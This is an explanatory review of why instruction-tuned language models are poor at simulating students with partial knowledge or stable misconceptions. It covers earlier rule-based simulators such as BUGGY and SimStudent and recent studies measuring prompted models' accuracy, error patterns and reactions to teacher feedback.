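# Why instruction-tuned language models are poor at playing students who do not fully understand

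## Simulated students and the models asked to play them

A simulated student is a program that stands in for a real learner by producing answers, errors or dialogue turns. Researchers have written such programs since the 1970s, at first as small sets of explicit rules. Most recent ones run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. These models can easily sound like pupils, but they have much more trouble making the mistakes a particular pupil would make.

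Suppose a teacher sets 82 − 25 and a pupil writes 63 instead of 57. The pupil has subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, taking 2 from 8 to get 6 and 2 from 5 to get 3. The bottom digit in the units column is larger than the top one, so the pupil should have borrowed a ten from the 80 and subtracted 5 from 12.

### What a wrong answer predicts

If the pupil believes that subtraction works this way, the error is a misconception, a stable wrong rule that produces predictable errors on the problems it applies to. The same pupil will answer 57 instead of 43 for 81 − 38, but will correctly answer 56 for 79 − 23, because no column there requires borrowing. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, drew on several thousand subtraction tests and called misconceptions of this kind bugs. They accepted a bug only when it generated the answers to an entire test, so it had to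 predict both which problems the pupil would get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers.

A slip is a one-off error by a pupil who knows the right method. For example, the pupil meant to borrow but lost track and subtracted the wrong way round. The best prediction of that pupil's answer to 81 − 38 is the correct one, 43.

A pupil who has never learned to borrow has a knowledge gap. With no rule to apply, right or wrong, the pupil gets stuck at the units column of 81 − 38. Brown and VanLehn called this an impasse and observed that pupils, unlike most computer programs, rarely stop there and instead improvise. One swaps the digits in that column and gets 57, another writes a zero there and gets 50, and a third gives up on the problem. Someone who knows about the gap can therefore predict where the pupil will have trouble, but not which wrong answer the pupil will give.

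Improvised answers can also become habits, which makes the distinction between a gap and a misconception less clear. Brown and VanLehn theorize that the smaller-from-larger bug begins as a repair by a pupil who lacks the borrowing step. They found pupils who kept the same bug for months. They also had anecdotal evidence of pupils who followed one bug consistently on one test and a different one a couple of days later, each bug being a different repair for the same impasse.

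Forgetting is the loss of something the pupil once knew. On the day of the test it can look exactly like a gap, and in Brown and VanLehn's theory both are procedures with a missing piece. The two differ over time. If a pupil has forgotten how to borrow, older worksheets contain correct borrowing, success becomes less likely as weeks pass without practice, and a short reminder may restore the method, which a pupil with a gap would have to learn from the beginning.

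The answer 63 fits all four, so a simulated student that writes it has shown very little so far. What it writes next will be more informative.

### Programs that held only a pupil's knowledge

The early simulated students did well on this test because their designers had built them around the error. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) described BUGGY, a computer game in which teachers diagnose an artificial pupil. Brown and Burton published a journal article on the work in 1978. The program divided a skill such as subtraction into component procedures, including finding the difference in one column, borrowing, and looking up a number fact. It stored the correct version of each procedure along with faulty ones, two or three on average. When a faulty version replaced the correct one, the program worked every problem as a pupil with that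 bug would. With the smaller-from-larger bug, for example, it calculated 15300 − 9522 as 14222 instead of 5778.

In the game, one answer was not enough to identify the artificial pupil's rule. When the pupil answered 13 for 17 + 5, a team of teachers decided that it was adding the carried 1 back into the same column, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. That rule fits the first answer, but it gives 51 for 21 + 39, and the pupil answered 15. All the pupil's answers in the exchange fit a cruder rule, which is to add up all the digits.

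Real pupils could be just as misleading. Brown and colleagues described a boy who, whenever a column added up to ten or more, wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units. For much of a school year, his teacher believed he answered arithmetic problems at random. When a word problem called for 2975 + 1828, he answered 3191 instead of 4803, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. The researchers believed that pupils follow procedures very ably but that the procedures are often wrong.

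Others applied the approach to algebra. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace this work through Sleeman and Matz to Payne and Squibb, who recorded misconceptions as mal-rules, each an exact faulty step in a procedure. In one common mal-rule, the student multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5. Anyone can check whether a simulated student follows such a rule.

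Somebody had to anticipate and catalogue every error by hand, as Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla (2025) point out in their review, *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*. Brown and VanLehn had tried to avoid this by deriving bugs from general principles. They deleted steps from the correct procedure and applied a fixed set of repairs. Their theory generated 33 procedures, 21 of which matched known bugs, but the catalogue of observed bugs already had 89 entries. From the 1990s many researchers turned to Bayesian knowledge tracing, a statistical method that estimates from a pupil's record whether the pupil has mastered a skill, allowing for slips and lucky guesses. It scales much better, but Liu and colleagues note that such methods track whether a student answers correctly and leave out why.

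Some misconceptions come from the lessons themselves. Brown and VanLehn described pupils who always borrow from the leftmost digit, and so get 427 for 733 − 216 instead of 517. A pupil who has practised borrowing only on two-digit numbers could easily arrive at that rule, because in those the leftmost digit is always the correct one to borrow from. If a program could learn from a lesson as pupils do, lesson writers could test the lesson on it first and find problems like this early. *Two Pseudo-Students* (VanLehn, 1990) proposed machine learning programs for this purpose. Later in the decade, VanLehn and colleagues set out three uses for simulated students. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists them as teacher training, learning by teaching or in collaboration, and trying out instruction during its development.

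SimStudent, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, was the most developed attempt at a simulated student that learns. *Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners* (Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues, 2015) explains how it learns a rule. A human author enters an equation such as 2x = 8. If the program has no rule that applies, the author demonstrates the step "divide 2". SimStudent then searches for a combination of its built-in functions that reproduces the step, and generalises where on the screen to find the inputs. As the author marks its later attempts right or wrong, it narrows the conditions under which it uses the rule.

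What SimStudent learned depended heavily on those built-in functions. *A Computational Model of How Learner Errors Arise from Weak Prior Knowledge* (Matsuda, Lee and colleagues, 2009) compared a version that had functions specific to algebra, such as "get the denominator", with one that had some of these replaced by shallow ones, such as "get the first number". After being shown that x/3 = 5 calls for multiplying by 3, the shallow version could conclude that it should multiply both sides by whatever number is there, and then multiply by 4 in 4x = 2. Multiplying by a number in the equation when that does not help was also the most frequent error pattern in logs from 71 real algebra students.

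After 20 training problems, the version with algebraic knowledge scored 82% on the test steps and the shallow version scored 66%. But the shallow version simulated students better. It reproduced as many as 22 errors that real students had made on the 11 test problems, while the knowledgeable version reproduced hardly any.

Matsuda and colleagues could act on that finding because they chose which functions the program received. Every program in this tradition contained only the knowledge its developers gave it or let it acquire. This gave developers control over what the programs knew, but it did not make the programs accurate. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues cite a systematic review of work from 2010 to 2019, which found that almost half the studies of simulated learners offered no formal validation and that the models covered only "narrow aspects of student learning".

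### Language models in the role

A language model starts with far more knowledge than the student it is asked to play. It first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The collection includes arithmetic textbooks, but also pupils' mistakes and teachers' descriptions of them. If a worksheet shows ten subtractions in which the pupil never borrows, an eleventh with the same mistake is a sensible continuation, and a base model's training does not particularly steer it towards the correct answer.

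Developers then train the base model further to turn it into an assistant. They train it on example requests paired with good replies. Human raters, or other models, compare alternative replies to the same request, and another round of training makes the preferred kind more likely. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, developers can reward correct answers directly. Nearly all of this training pushes the resulting instruction-tuned model towards answering the question, getting it right and fixing an error once someone points it out. Yuan and colleagues describe mainstream models as "broadly capable, self-correcting, and prosocial", a description that fits a good assistant but not most nine-year-olds doing subtraction.

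The easiest way to get such a model to play a student is a role-play prompt, a written instruction that describes the character, such as a nine-year-old who always takes the smaller digit from the larger and is sure that this is correct. An instruction-tuned model working from such a prompt, with no further training, is a prompted simulator. The prompt becomes part of the text that the model continues but changes none of the model's internal settings, so whatever allowed the model to work out 57 before the prompt is still in place. Matsuda and colleagues could leave "get the denominator" out of SimStudent, but someone writing a prompt can only ask a language model to behave as though something were missing.

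Reasoning models add a further complication because they write out intermediate working before they answer. In this working, which is often long and often hidden from the user, they divide the problem into steps, try approaches and check results. Developers train this habit largely by rewarding working that ends in a correct answer. When such a model plays the pupil, it can first calculate that 82 − 25 is 57 and then work out what the pupil would have written, even though a pupil with the misconception would never have reached 57.

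Yuan and colleagues use the term "competence paradox" for the tension in asking a broadly capable model to behave like a partly knowledgeable learner. The role requires the model to refrain from finding right answers and repairing mistakes, which its training has made it good at.

None of this makes the role impossible by definition. BUGGY's players could all subtract, and they had to finish each round by answering five problems exactly as the artificial pupil would. Yuan and colleagues ask a simulated student to keep this up for longer. It should apply its misconception wherever the misconception is relevant, hold to it across problems of the same form and over a whole conversation, and everywhere else perform at the pupil's level, with neither expert shortcuts nor random mistakes. The pupil at the start would answer 63, then 57 on 81 − 38, then a correct 56 on 79 − 23, and would give the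 same answers after ten minutes of talk. They worry that language models instead produce an expert's solution with an error added on the surface. They base this on how the models work. Measurements are needed to show how often it happens and whether a model can set its knowledge aside at all, which is harder to establish.

How much it matters depends on what the simulated student is for. Developers of tutoring systems test their software on simulated students before real students use it. Trainee teachers practise on them because classroom placements offer few hours and, as Yuan and colleagues note, cannot guarantee a good range of pupils. In learning by teaching, a real pupil learns by explaining the subject to a simulated one. Human experts can play the simulated pupil by feigning ignorance, but this takes too much labour to do for large numbers of pupils. Exam writers use simulated students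 to estimate how difficult a question will be.

For that last purpose, it is enough that the right proportion of a large group of simulated students fail the question, preferably with the wrong answers that real students choose, and nobody needs to talk to them. The other three uses involve teaching, so the student's reaction to an explanation matters as much as the first answer. If the simulated student gives up the smaller-from-larger rule as soon as a trainee objects, the trainee has practised only the easy part of the lesson and may well conclude that objecting is enough to correct the mistake.

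## Playing a student who knows only part of the subject

Most pupils can do some of the problems on a worksheet but not others. They get right the problems that need only what they have mastered and go wrong on the rest, often in a predictable way. Partial knowledge is therefore a pattern across problems, and pupils with quite different patterns can have the same score.

Suppose Anna and Ben take a test of ten questions. Two are subtractions without borrowing, four are subtractions with borrowing, and four ask for the sum of two fractions. Anna always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger but adds fractions correctly. Ben borrows correctly but adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms separately, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5. Each answers six questions correctly. A crude simulator with a 60% chance of getting any question right also averages six correct answers.

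| Correct answers | No borrowing (2) | Borrowing (4) | Fractions (4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 0 | 4 | 60% |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 0 | 60% |
| Crude simulator, on average | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 60% |

Anna and Ben get the same result, right or wrong, on only two of the ten questions. The simulator agrees with Anna on an average of 5.2 of the ten, matching her on 60% of the six she gets right and 40% of the four she gets wrong. A program that answered everything correctly would agree with her on six, so by this measure, lowering the program's score to match Anna's makes it a worse simulation of her.

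The problem remains when the simulator represents a whole class. If half the pupils are like Anna and half like Ben, everyone solves the two easy subtractions and half the class solves each of the other questions. The simulator gets each of the ten questions right 60% of the time, so an exam writer who relied on it would conclude that 82 − 25 is no harder than 79 − 23. It is also no use for trying out a lesson. Teaching borrowing could raise Anna's score to 100% and would not help Ben, but the simulator can't reproduce these effects because its errors have no cause that a lesson could remove.

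Two recent papers build their methods around this distinction. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) criticises earlier simulations for assuming that students' errors differ "in frequency rather than in kind", and sorts real students into five types by their answers. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) gives a simulated student a separate probability of having mastered each piece of knowledge, so that its errors are concentrated in questions that require knowledge it lacks.

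### Getting the score down

A language model that answers everything correctly cannot show any such pattern, so it first has to get some questions wrong. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt could make models do this, using 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems. In one problem, Aliya is three years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The model has to work out the father's age.

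At first the researchers described each student in a single sentence, as performing above or below average in maths, and the model gave identical answers for both. They then wrote much longer descriptions. The low-performing middle-school student struggles with arithmetic, misreads questions, lacks confidence, counts on fingers and gets anxious. The prompt told the model to make realistic mistakes that fit these difficulties and to mark each mistake with a comment. The high-performing student is quick and confident and makes no mistakes.

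Seven models played both students, with three runs each. In the first condition, the models received only the description. In the second, they also received an example of how such a student answers, which for the low performer ended in a wrong answer. In the third, they had to check their first answer against the description and revise it to fit the role better.

| Accuracy as the low-performing student (%) | No role | Description only | With an example | After revision |
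|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 62.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 88.0 | 74.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

In Senthil Kumar and colleagues' results, four of the seven models lost between 12 and 29 points when they received only the description, so a detailed prompt could lower the score of several models. The paper says that most models lost less than five points, but only GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and o1 did.

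The only reasoning model in the group, o1, scored 99% in both roles, although it sounded lost when playing the weak student. In that role, it often wrote down a mistake, then noticed it and went on to the correct answer. GPT-4o rated the contrast between the two students' answers at 2.7 for o1, on a scale from 1 (none) to 3 (strong). GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings.

Even the tone of a simulated student may not be very realistic. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares models' reasoning with what real learners said while they worked through problems. The models wrote fluent, coherent steps, while the learners spoke in fragments, sounded unsure and made more errors. *StudentSim* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Martynova and colleagues in which teachers found simulated students too attentive and their language too sophisticated.

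Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its score the most, but its accuracy varied too much between conditions to suggest that it was playing one consistent student. Its accuracy was 74% with the description alone, 93% once the prompt included an example of a weak student's wrong answer, and 27% after revision. When the researchers also gave the student a racial background (African American, white or Hispanic), accuracy after revision rose to between 88% and 91%. Adding a line to the description would not change a real pupil's command of arithmetic by 60 points.

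Senthil Kumar and colleagues say they were testing whether models follow such instructions, not trying to reproduce real students. Their description also never names anything the student has not learned. It calls for careless errors and misreadings, which are mostly slips that could occur on any question. The role does not specify which problems the student should get wrong, so nobody can check whether Claude's 73 wrong answers in 100 fall on the right ones.

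These models are old by now, the newest dating from December 2024. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 4,183 questions. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, a US college admission test. The researchers told each model to answer as a weak, average or strong student. Scores typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 92.4% of the SAT maths questions right with no role and 91.4% as a weak student. On the medical questions, 12 of the 21 models did slightly better as weak students than with no role.

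The prompts explain some of the difference between the two studies. Li and colleagues described weak students only briefly because they wanted to see how the models would interpret the idea. Short descriptions had also failed for Senthil Kumar and colleagues. A long list of difficulties might well have lowered GPT-5's score further, although such a list made no difference to o1.

The same thing happened with models from 2026. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used 750 questions from reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken. The prompt asked six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and added that the student may not always answer correctly. The real pupils averaged 68.7%. The models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%, with GPT-5.4 at 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash the highest. Two of the models also received the prompt in Norwegian,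 which made almost no difference.

### Missing the questions that students miss

Balog and Bakken then tried to lower the average with a version of the prompt that described a below-average reader who gets only about 65–70% of questions right and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored almost exactly as before. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within about seven points of the real average, so a prompt can sometimes produce roughly the requested number of errors.

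They also took the models' original answers and randomly changed correct ones to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. This is nearly the same as the crude simulator in the example above. To test whether the simulated pupils found the same questions hard as real pupils did, they ranked the questions by how many simulated pupils answered each one correctly and compared this with the ranking for real pupils. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

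The rank correlation between two separate groups of real pupils was 0.845, so real children largely find the same questions hard. With random changes to the answers, the correlation was 0.065 for Llama and 0.090 for Gemini, even though the average score was now almost perfect. Gemini with the below-average prompt reached 0.320, the best result from a prompt alone. But pure guessing reached 0.319, probably because guessers, like children, do better on true-or-false questions than on questions that require ticking exactly the right set of boxes.

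*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) has the most detailed comparison by school grade. The researchers gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice maths and reading questions from the US National Assessment of Educational Progress for grades 4, 8 and 12. They knew what share of real students had chosen each option.

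To place models and students on one scale, they used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

They set the average student's ability at zero and estimated b as ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of real students who answered the question correctly. If 60% of students get a question right, its difficulty b is about −0.41, and the formula gives a student of average ability a 60% chance of answering correctly. If abilities follow a normal distribution, each θ corresponds to a percentile. The average student is at the 50th, and a student with θ = 1 is at about the 84th.

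When given no role, most of the models scored far above the average student. Llama 3.1 70B scored at the 99.6th percentile in fourth-grade maths. The researchers then told each model to answer as an average student in the grade being tested. Their longest prompt told the model to consider first whether such a student would probably get the question right and, if not, to give the most likely wrong answer.

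These instructions changed many of the scores, but often didn't bring them close to the average student's. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from the 89th percentile to the 45th in fourth-grade maths, which is close to average, but from the 71st to the 12th in eighth-grade maths, well below average. In fourth-grade reading, Qwen2.5 7B fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th, about where random guessing would have put it. The reasoning model o3-mini rose from the 95th percentile to the 99th in twelfth-grade maths. Mistral 7B came fairly close to average in reading, scoring between the 55th and 69th percentiles in all three grades. No combination of model and prompt matched the average student across both subjects and all grades.

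Even a language model at exactly the 50th percentile might not be much like an average student. In the Rasch model, people who get the same number of questions right on the same test receive the same ability estimate, whichever questions they miss, so Anna and Ben would have the same percentile.

Kochmar went further in an interview. She found that simulated students "fail in different ways than humans" and that grade-level prompts did not reliably bring out human misconceptions, such as doing operations in the wrong order (Sparks, 2025, *How AI Simulations Match Up to Real Students*, Education Week). This is quite plausible, but the published results cannot confirm it because the paper scores each answer only as right or wrong and does not compare the wrong options that models and students chose.

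### Making the mistakes that students make

Wrong answers are easier to study if researchers ask for them directly. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models for programs that a student might plausibly have written. Each program had to run but contain exactly one logic error. They compared these with about 74,000 different faulty programs that undergraduates in an introductory Java course had submitted for the same 37 exercises.

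Researchers measured how many changes to a program's structure would turn each simulated student program into the most similar real one. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 16 changes with its best prompt, while GPT-5 averaged between 81 and 101 depending on the prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 57 and 87. For most models, the number of changes was higher on exercises that had taken students many attempts, which are presumably the ones where teachers would most want realistic errors.

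Two annotators also judged a mixture of student programs and programs by Claude Sonnet 4 without knowing the source of each. They took 164 of Claude's 196 programs (83.7%) for student work. Keramati and colleagues do not report how often the annotators recognised real student programs as such. If the annotators called nearly everything student work, the 83.7% would be very weak evidence that Claude's programs resemble those of students.

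The annotators' other ratings are more useful. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how authentic the error seemed, Claude's programs averaged 4.27 and real students' programs averaged only 3.78. Claude mostly produced textbook errors. Faulty conditions and off-by-one or edge-case errors made up 68% of its programs, compared with 37% of the students'. Another 28% of the students' programs did not fit any single category, often because the whole approach was wrong or several things had gone wrong at once, compared with only 7% of Claude's. Some of the difference arose because the researchers had asked Claude for exactly one error per program.

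Models can write programs with convincing individual errors, at least when asked for one, and these programs are useful for practice in finding bugs. But they don't represent a particular student's work. To simulate a student, the model would also have to decide which exercises that student gets right and repeat the same misunderstanding wherever it applies.

Another approach is to study the errors that models make without being asked to. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, gave models of various sizes 3,202 multiple-choice questions on subjects from biology to reading comprehension. Each question had one correct option and three wrong ones, and at least 50 real students had answered it. When a model chose a wrong option, it chose the one most popular with students between 49% and 59% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give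 33%.

This could be closer to real students than it sounds, because students who get a question wrong do not all choose the same option either. In an example that Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk use to explain their method, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so 46% of those who get the question wrong choose the most popular wrong option. The paper does not give the corresponding figure for its real data, so it is hard to know how much room for improvement there is.

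The resemblance weakened when the researchers instead calculated how likely each model was to write out the text of each answer, without showing it the options together. The share dropped to between 39% and 44%. They also checked whether models gave more probability to the wrong options that more students chose. For models with at least seven billion parameters, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.37 with lettered options and between 0.13 and 0.18 with the answer text. Models seem to favor some of the same wrong answers as students, but they are far from reproducing students' choices.

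These natural errors also become rarer as models improve. The smallest Qwen model got 1,781 of the questions wrong and the largest only 435, or 14%, while students got about 40% wrong. A weak model therefore makes more student-like errors, but they reflect gaps in its own knowledge, which may not match a particular student's. A strong model makes few natural errors on school questions and has to invent the rest. *StudentSim* cites direct measurements by Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), who found that simulated students differ systematically from real ones in how many problems they solve and in the types of error they make.

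### Simulated children

Some researchers have had more success. Srivatsa and colleagues cite 2024 work by Benedetto and colleagues in which a one-sentence prompt was enough for GPT-4 to imitate weak, average and strong students on exam questions, though not equally well at every level. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, by Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), has a title that contradicts most of the work above.

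Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. The conversations contained two classic tests of whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. In one, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. Three-year-olds often choose the drawer, where the chocolate really is, and most children choose the cupboard from about age four. In the other test, the child finds pencils in a candy box and has to say what a sister who has not looked inside will expect to find in it.

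Some prompts simply gave the child's age. Others had the model first explain, as an expert, how children come to understand other minds. A third kind gave no age and began with about 100 lines of a real child's conversation, so the model had to infer the child's level from how the child talked. Overall, older simulated children answered correctly more often and used more complex language, so the models had not given every child an adult's abilities.

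GPT-4 was still too accurate in some conditions. On the chocolate test, it was often right even when playing a one-year-old. The paper is inconsistent about the prompts that began with real conversation. Its discussion describes them as the most effective way to simulate a particular age group, but its abstract cites them as a case where GPT-4 was too accurate.

Milička and colleagues argue that every test of what a model can do also tests how well the examiner has described the character. This is a fair objection to the negative results, because several of them rest on one-sentence prompts and Senthil Kumar and colleagues obtained large drops in score with longer ones. Poor description is a weaker explanation for o1's result, since o1 had the same detailed description as the other models and still scored 99%.

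The task was also easier for the models. Psychologists have written about these two tests for decades, including when children start to pass them and what wrong answer younger children give, and Milička and colleagues think it plausible that the models had seen such material in training. A model playing a three-year-old needs to make only one well-known mistake on one well-known question, while a model playing Anna has to work out which of ten questions need borrowing, get exactly those wrong in her particular way, and answer the other six correctly.

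The model sometimes failed to reproduce even the well-known mistake. In one conversation, it played a two-year-old who correctly answered that Maxi would look in the cupboard. It added a note that children of this age do not yet understand that others can have different beliefs, and gave this as the reason for the correct answer.

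## Keeping a misconception while being taught

Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and so answers 63 for 82 − 25. The teacher can respond in one of three ways. She can explain that the pupil calculated 5 − 2 instead of 2 − 5 and should have borrowed a ten. She can warn about a mistake the pupil did not make, such as adding the numbers instead of subtracting them. Or she can say only that the answer is wrong and ask for another try.

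Only the first response contains the step the pupil lacks. After either of the other two, a pupil who believes in the smaller-from-larger rule can check the working, find nothing wrong and write 63 again. A pupil who writes 57 instead must have got the correct method from somewhere other than the teacher. A real pupil who does this probably made a slip and could borrow all along. When a language model does it, the likely source is the model's own arithmetic. A simulated student's reaction to a correction can therefore show whether it is holding on to the misconception or has only written down a wrong answer.

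### Three kinds of feedback

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) describes an experiment based on this idea, in which the three responses are called targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A language model wrote the targeted feedback from a description of the true misconception, and the misaligned feedback from a description of a different misconception in the same area of maths. Both were at most three sentences long and did not reveal the answer. The generic feedback was always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

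About 1,000 problems came from each of two collections. Malrule pairs maths problems with the wrong answers that particular mal-rules produce. Eedi, named after a British online maths platform, contains real multiple-choice questions whose wrong options are labelled with the misconceptions behind them.

Seven instruction-tuned models played the student. The researchers told each model that it was learning maths, believed its answer was correct and should respond naturally, as a real student would. They then gave it the problem, the wrong answer and the teacher's feedback, and asked what the student now thought the answer was. They did not tell the model which misconception had led to the wrong answer, so it had to work that out.

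They measured the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the simulated student changed its wrong answer to the correct one. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the flip rates after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the Selective Flip Score (SFS) is:

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

A simulated student scores 1 if it always flips after targeted feedback and never otherwise. It scores 0 if it flips equally often whatever the teacher says, but also if it never flips, so the score is hard to interpret without the flip rates.

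On the Malrule problems, Llama 3.3 70B had flip rates of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.73. The average of the last two is 0.81, which gives an SFS of 0.10. Feedback on the actual misconception produced a correct answer only ten percentage points more often than feedback that should not have helped at all. Most of the other models did worse:

| Model | F_T, Malrule | F_M, Malrule | F_G, Malrule | SFS, Malrule | SFS, Eedi |
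|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 80B Instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Even the two Llama models' scores are less impressive than they look. The SFS can be rewritten as a sum of two parts:

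SFS = (F_T − F_M) + ½(F_M − F_G)

The first part measures how much it matters that the teacher diagnosed the right mistake. The second measures how much better a detailed hint works than "try again", even if the hint is about the wrong mistake. For Llama 3.3 70B on Malrule, the first part is 0.02 and the second is 0.08. The model used the hints, but a hint about the wrong mistake worked nearly as well as one about its own.

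In one problem, the student has to solve |x + 1| = −14 and answers 13. The equation has no solution, because an absolute value is never negative. The teacher explained this in the targeted feedback, but in the misaligned feedback said only that the bars apply to the whole of x + 1, without mentioning negative values. Qwen3 80B Thinking, playing the student, still replied to the misaligned feedback that it had totally forgotten that absolute values can't be negative, and concluded that there was no solution.

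Do and colleagues call this behaviour sycophantic, a word that usually describes a model agreeing with someone to please them. But simple agreement, such as "Oh, you're right. The answer is 57", was rare. The models usually gave a reason for the new answer and often connected it to what the teacher had said. The researchers conclude that the models solved the problem again from their own knowledge, which fits the flip rates well. This misleads a trainee teacher more than empty agreement would, because a trainee who gives the wrong diagnosis then hears the pupil explain the right idea and has good reason to think the diagnosis was correct.

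### Explaining a belief and then dropping it

In the first of two attempts to get the models to keep the misconception, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling the student to consider whether the feedback connected to how it had approached the problem. The SFS still ranged only from 0.00 to 0.14. The two Llama models improved on Malrule, from about 0.10 to 0.14, mainly because they dropped the misconception less often when the teacher said only "try again". For the larger Llama model, the gap between targeted and misaligned feedback stayed at 0.02.

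In the second attempt, the model had to explain its wrong answer in one sentence before the teacher responded. Defending an answer might make the student more reluctant to drop it. Another language model judged whether each explanation was coherent and fitted the misconception. Several models, particularly stronger ones, explained their answers very well but abandoned the belief once they received feedback, and the SFS stayed about as low as before. Qwen3 4B explained its answers poorly and then gave more confused replies and more new wrong answers than before.

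The stronger models were not told the misconception, but their good explanations show that they could often infer it from the wrong answer, so a lack of information about the student's belief doesn't explain why they flipped. They didn't use that belief to decide what the student would say next.

Models can also give up a character's mistaken beliefs in roles unrelated to school. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character questions and answers for each of 15 historical characters. As Darwin, for example, the model might state that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. The researchers placed such a statement in the model's previous reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Although this challenge, like "try again", contains no argument, the model maintained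 the character's belief only 14.2% of the time. It almost always answered in character when asked about its name, birthplace and occupation. More intensive character training raised the 14.2% figure to 62.3%.

Do and colleagues describe the failure as intrinsic to simulating students by prompting, but their experiments do not establish this. Both of their prompts were short, and neither named the misconception or told the student to keep it. A fair test of prompting should include at least one prompt that does.

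### Simulated pupils in conversation with teachers

In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) examined prompted simulators with much fuller instructions. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, had developed the simulators so that teachers and trainees could practise drawing out a pupil's thinking. The conversations were also far longer than a single round of feedback, and those about subtraction averaged almost 38 turns.

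The pupil in the subtraction conversations is Raphael, a third-grader who has calculated 325 − 74 as 351 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. According to his profile, he knows subtraction facts up to 20, understands place value and can carry in addition, but does not understand borrowing. The profile also specifies that if a teacher tries to teach him, he may follow directions for the moment, but he does not learn the method, goes back to his own on the next problem and says things like "I prefer to do it my way."

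Cecilia, a first-grader, adds by drawing circles and counting on from whichever number the teacher mentions first. She does not understand that 6 + 2 and 2 + 6 are the same. Caleb, a fifth-grader, has identified a mystery powder as baking soda and believes he needed to test all five of its properties, although fewer would have been enough.

Xu and colleagues use the term competence leakage for cases where a simulated student shows knowledge or insight that the assigned student lacks. In one form, knowledge leakage, the simulated student solves a problem in a way that its profile rules out. For example, a simulated student named Raphael is supposed to write subtraction problems down and take the smaller digit from the larger one each time. When a teacher asks him how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, he should get 315, but he immediately says 295. In the other form, metacognition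 leakage, the simulated student shows awareness of its own mistake or learns something it should not. In one conversation, Raphael says he thinks he went wrong by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one.

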